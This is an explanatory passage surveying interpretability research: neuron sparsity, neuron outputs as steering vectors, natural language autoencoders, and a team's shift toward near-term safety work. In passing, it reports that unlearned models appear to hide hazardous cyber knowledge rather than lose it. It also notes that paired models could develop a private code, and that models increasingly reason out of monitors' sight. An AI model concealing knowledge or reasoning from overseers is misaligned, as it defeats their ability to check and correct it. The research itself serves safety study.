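The sparsity result came from one model. To see whether it holds more widely, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The researchers fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. These are the results for the dense models, which have no router and use all their neurons on every token:

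| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed per token falls as models get larger in all four families. In Gemma 3 it drops from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed per token still rises about 20-fold.

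The Qwen model's figure also looks less impressive when more neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons, the share of neurons kept under the same rule rose from 7.8 to about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share to 12 percent.

A second objection is that neurons in mixture-of-experts models may appear selective because the router has already sorted the tokens, so few kinds of token reach each neuron. In two such models, the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective. They had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

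This suggests that reading a few neurons explains only a small part of what a large model does with a token, but it doesn't show that individual neurons are unreadable. The count covers everything that goes into a prediction, including grammar and formatting, so a particular fact could depend on far fewer neurons. The same researchers plan a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90 percent figure.

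### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors reaches a conclusion similar to Cammarata's through a more theoretical argument, which applies to models that use close to their full capacity. If both the residual stream and the neurons stored features in overlapping form, interference would produce too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. The residual stream also needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Gemma 3 27B, for instance, about 1.3 million neurons across all layers write into a stream with 5,376 dimensions.

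Linsefors also cites VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into subcomponents. It found fewer active MLP subcomponents than neurons, but we would expect more if the neurons were in superposition. This comparison holds only if VPD found all the active subcomponents.

This is a mixed result for steering because even a neuron that detects one thing cleanly sends its output into the crowded residual stream. One layer of Gemma 3 27B has 21,504 neurons, four times as many as the stream has dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap. The bound for overlapping directions implies that adding 10 along one of these vectors changes the readings along the others in that layer by a combined 17 or so on average, even if the vectors are spread as evenly as possible.

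### Tracing facts through neurons

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons write as well as what activates them. To read an output vector, they used the J-lens (short for Jacobian lens), which estimates how the remaining layers respond to a small change. In the notation used earlier for a context $c$, where $\mathbf{J}_c$ is that response, the J-lens uses the average

$$\bar{\mathbf{J}} = \mathbb{E}_c[\mathbf{J}_c] .$$

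This improves on the logit lens but still uses one map for all contexts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found in *Circuits Updates* that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. Their improved version fits a separate map to each cluster of activations and gives little weight to clusters with poor readouts.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B responds to prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and to prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" to the output in both cases, though it would look polysemantic from its inputs alone. Its activation is negative when it adds the name, and an automated description of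 what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If so, someone could add a neuron's vector at whichever layer works best for steering, not just the neuron's own.

Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although these generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable. That is useful for explaining an answer, but switching off one neuron to edit a fact will often leave the fact in place, because the model can reach it by another path.

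### Neuron outputs as steering vectors

A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether neurons are useful in practice. It treats a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The model adds $\mathbf{w}_j$ to the stream only when the context activates the neuron, but a researcher can add it anywhere, as with any other steering vector.

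Shone and Dunlap looked for suitable neurons by searching the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, the automated descriptions, and the J-lens readouts. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons. These neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. They were somewhat less successful at detecting harmful text. They generally did better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

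Neurons that match trained methods without any training are strong evidence that a unit can produce its concept. The result also suggests that a person can find such a unit, at least for the behaviours tested. It is much weaker evidence of isolation, because trained vectors are not known to be free of side effects, and a neuron that steers as well as one could have just as many.

The gate suggests a gentler edit. Instead of adding the vector at every token, one can multiply the neuron's own activation by a factor $s$, which changes the stream by

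$$(s - 1)\,a_j\,\mathbf{w}_j .$$

This leaves the model almost unchanged wherever the neuron is inactive. The drawback is that it cannot introduce the concept into a text where the neuron would have been inactive, so it cannot make the model bring up weddings in an unrelated conversation.

Shone and Dunlap used neurons to examine public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge behind something like a backdoor rather than remove it. The models do badly when tested on the material but seem to retain the facts.

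### Whether a readable neuron can be steered alone

A neuron can have a clear description and still be a poor unit to edit. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) distinguishes several tests researchers use for whether a unit has a single meaning: whether it is active on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or cannot be split further. These tests are related, but a unit can pass one and fail another. Most of the 2026 evidence concerns the first three, while steering a unit in isolation depends mainly on its causal role.

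The "John" neuron's output is easy to read, but suppressing it to change the author of the Gospel would also weaken the name of the password cracker John the Ripper. A neuron has only one output vector, so editing that vector affects all of its uses. The unit here is a name, which is only part of a fact but occurs in many facts.

The modes that Tigges and colleagues found create a further difficulty, because they differ in how a neuron interacts with other parts of the network. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes. When the neuron is active naturally, other active neurons help determine which meaning applies, but a researcher who adds only its output vector leaves them out. Strength matters too, since Hewitt trained one direction to steer for a different task at each of four coefficients. Neurons may behave better because they weren't trained to do this, but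 a description based on a neuron's natural range may not hold far outside it.

Neurons have an advantage over latents because they are the same for everyone who studies a given model, so a test of one neuron's side effects remains valid for other researchers. The RAVEL comparisons can't show whether MLP neurons would isolate facts any better, since the "neurons" in them are coordinates of the residual stream. A direct test would swap the activations of selected MLP neurons between Paris and Tokyo, and check whether Paris's country changes to Japan while its language stays French.

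### Editing a description of the activation

Both neurons and latents come from a fixed list. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders drop the list and describe a whole activation in ordinary text. The method, from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, uses two language models, both starting as copies of the one under study. A verbalizer $V$ takes an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A reconstructor $R$ reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

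$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\|\mathbf{h} - R(V(\mathbf{h}))\|_2^2\bigr] .$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error.

This loss does not require the text to make sense to a person, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to between 60 and 80 percent.

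The reconstructor makes steering possible. Someone can edit the description, rebuild an activation from each version, and use the difference:

$$\boldsymbol{\Delta} = R(\text{edited text}) - R(\text{original text}), \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}{\|\boldsymbol{\Delta}\|}$$

Whatever the description failed to capture stays in $\mathbf{h}$, much as the SAE error does when a researcher clamps a latent.

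Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description, then steered the model at that token only. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

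The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may have captured it imperfectly. They wanted to show that the descriptions are causally connected to the output, not to beat existing steering methods.

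The main attraction of text descriptions for steering is that any concept a user can put into words is available, including one for which an SAE has no latent. However, the loss does not reward the reconstructor for keeping the rest of the activation fixed when one word of the description changes. The vector $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$, which is a difference between two activations, may therefore carry unintended differences, as vectors from contrasting prompts may.

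The descriptions also contain false claims. For example, when a text is about a historical dynasty, the description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually fit the text's general theme, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. An edit to a detail that the verbalizer invented might have no clear target in the model.

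So far the descriptions have been more useful for finding problems than for steering. When an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, its descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. Correcting such data addresses the cause without editing activations.

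### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

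Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch bad behaviour by reading what they write. The team also has to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems, and often needs to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
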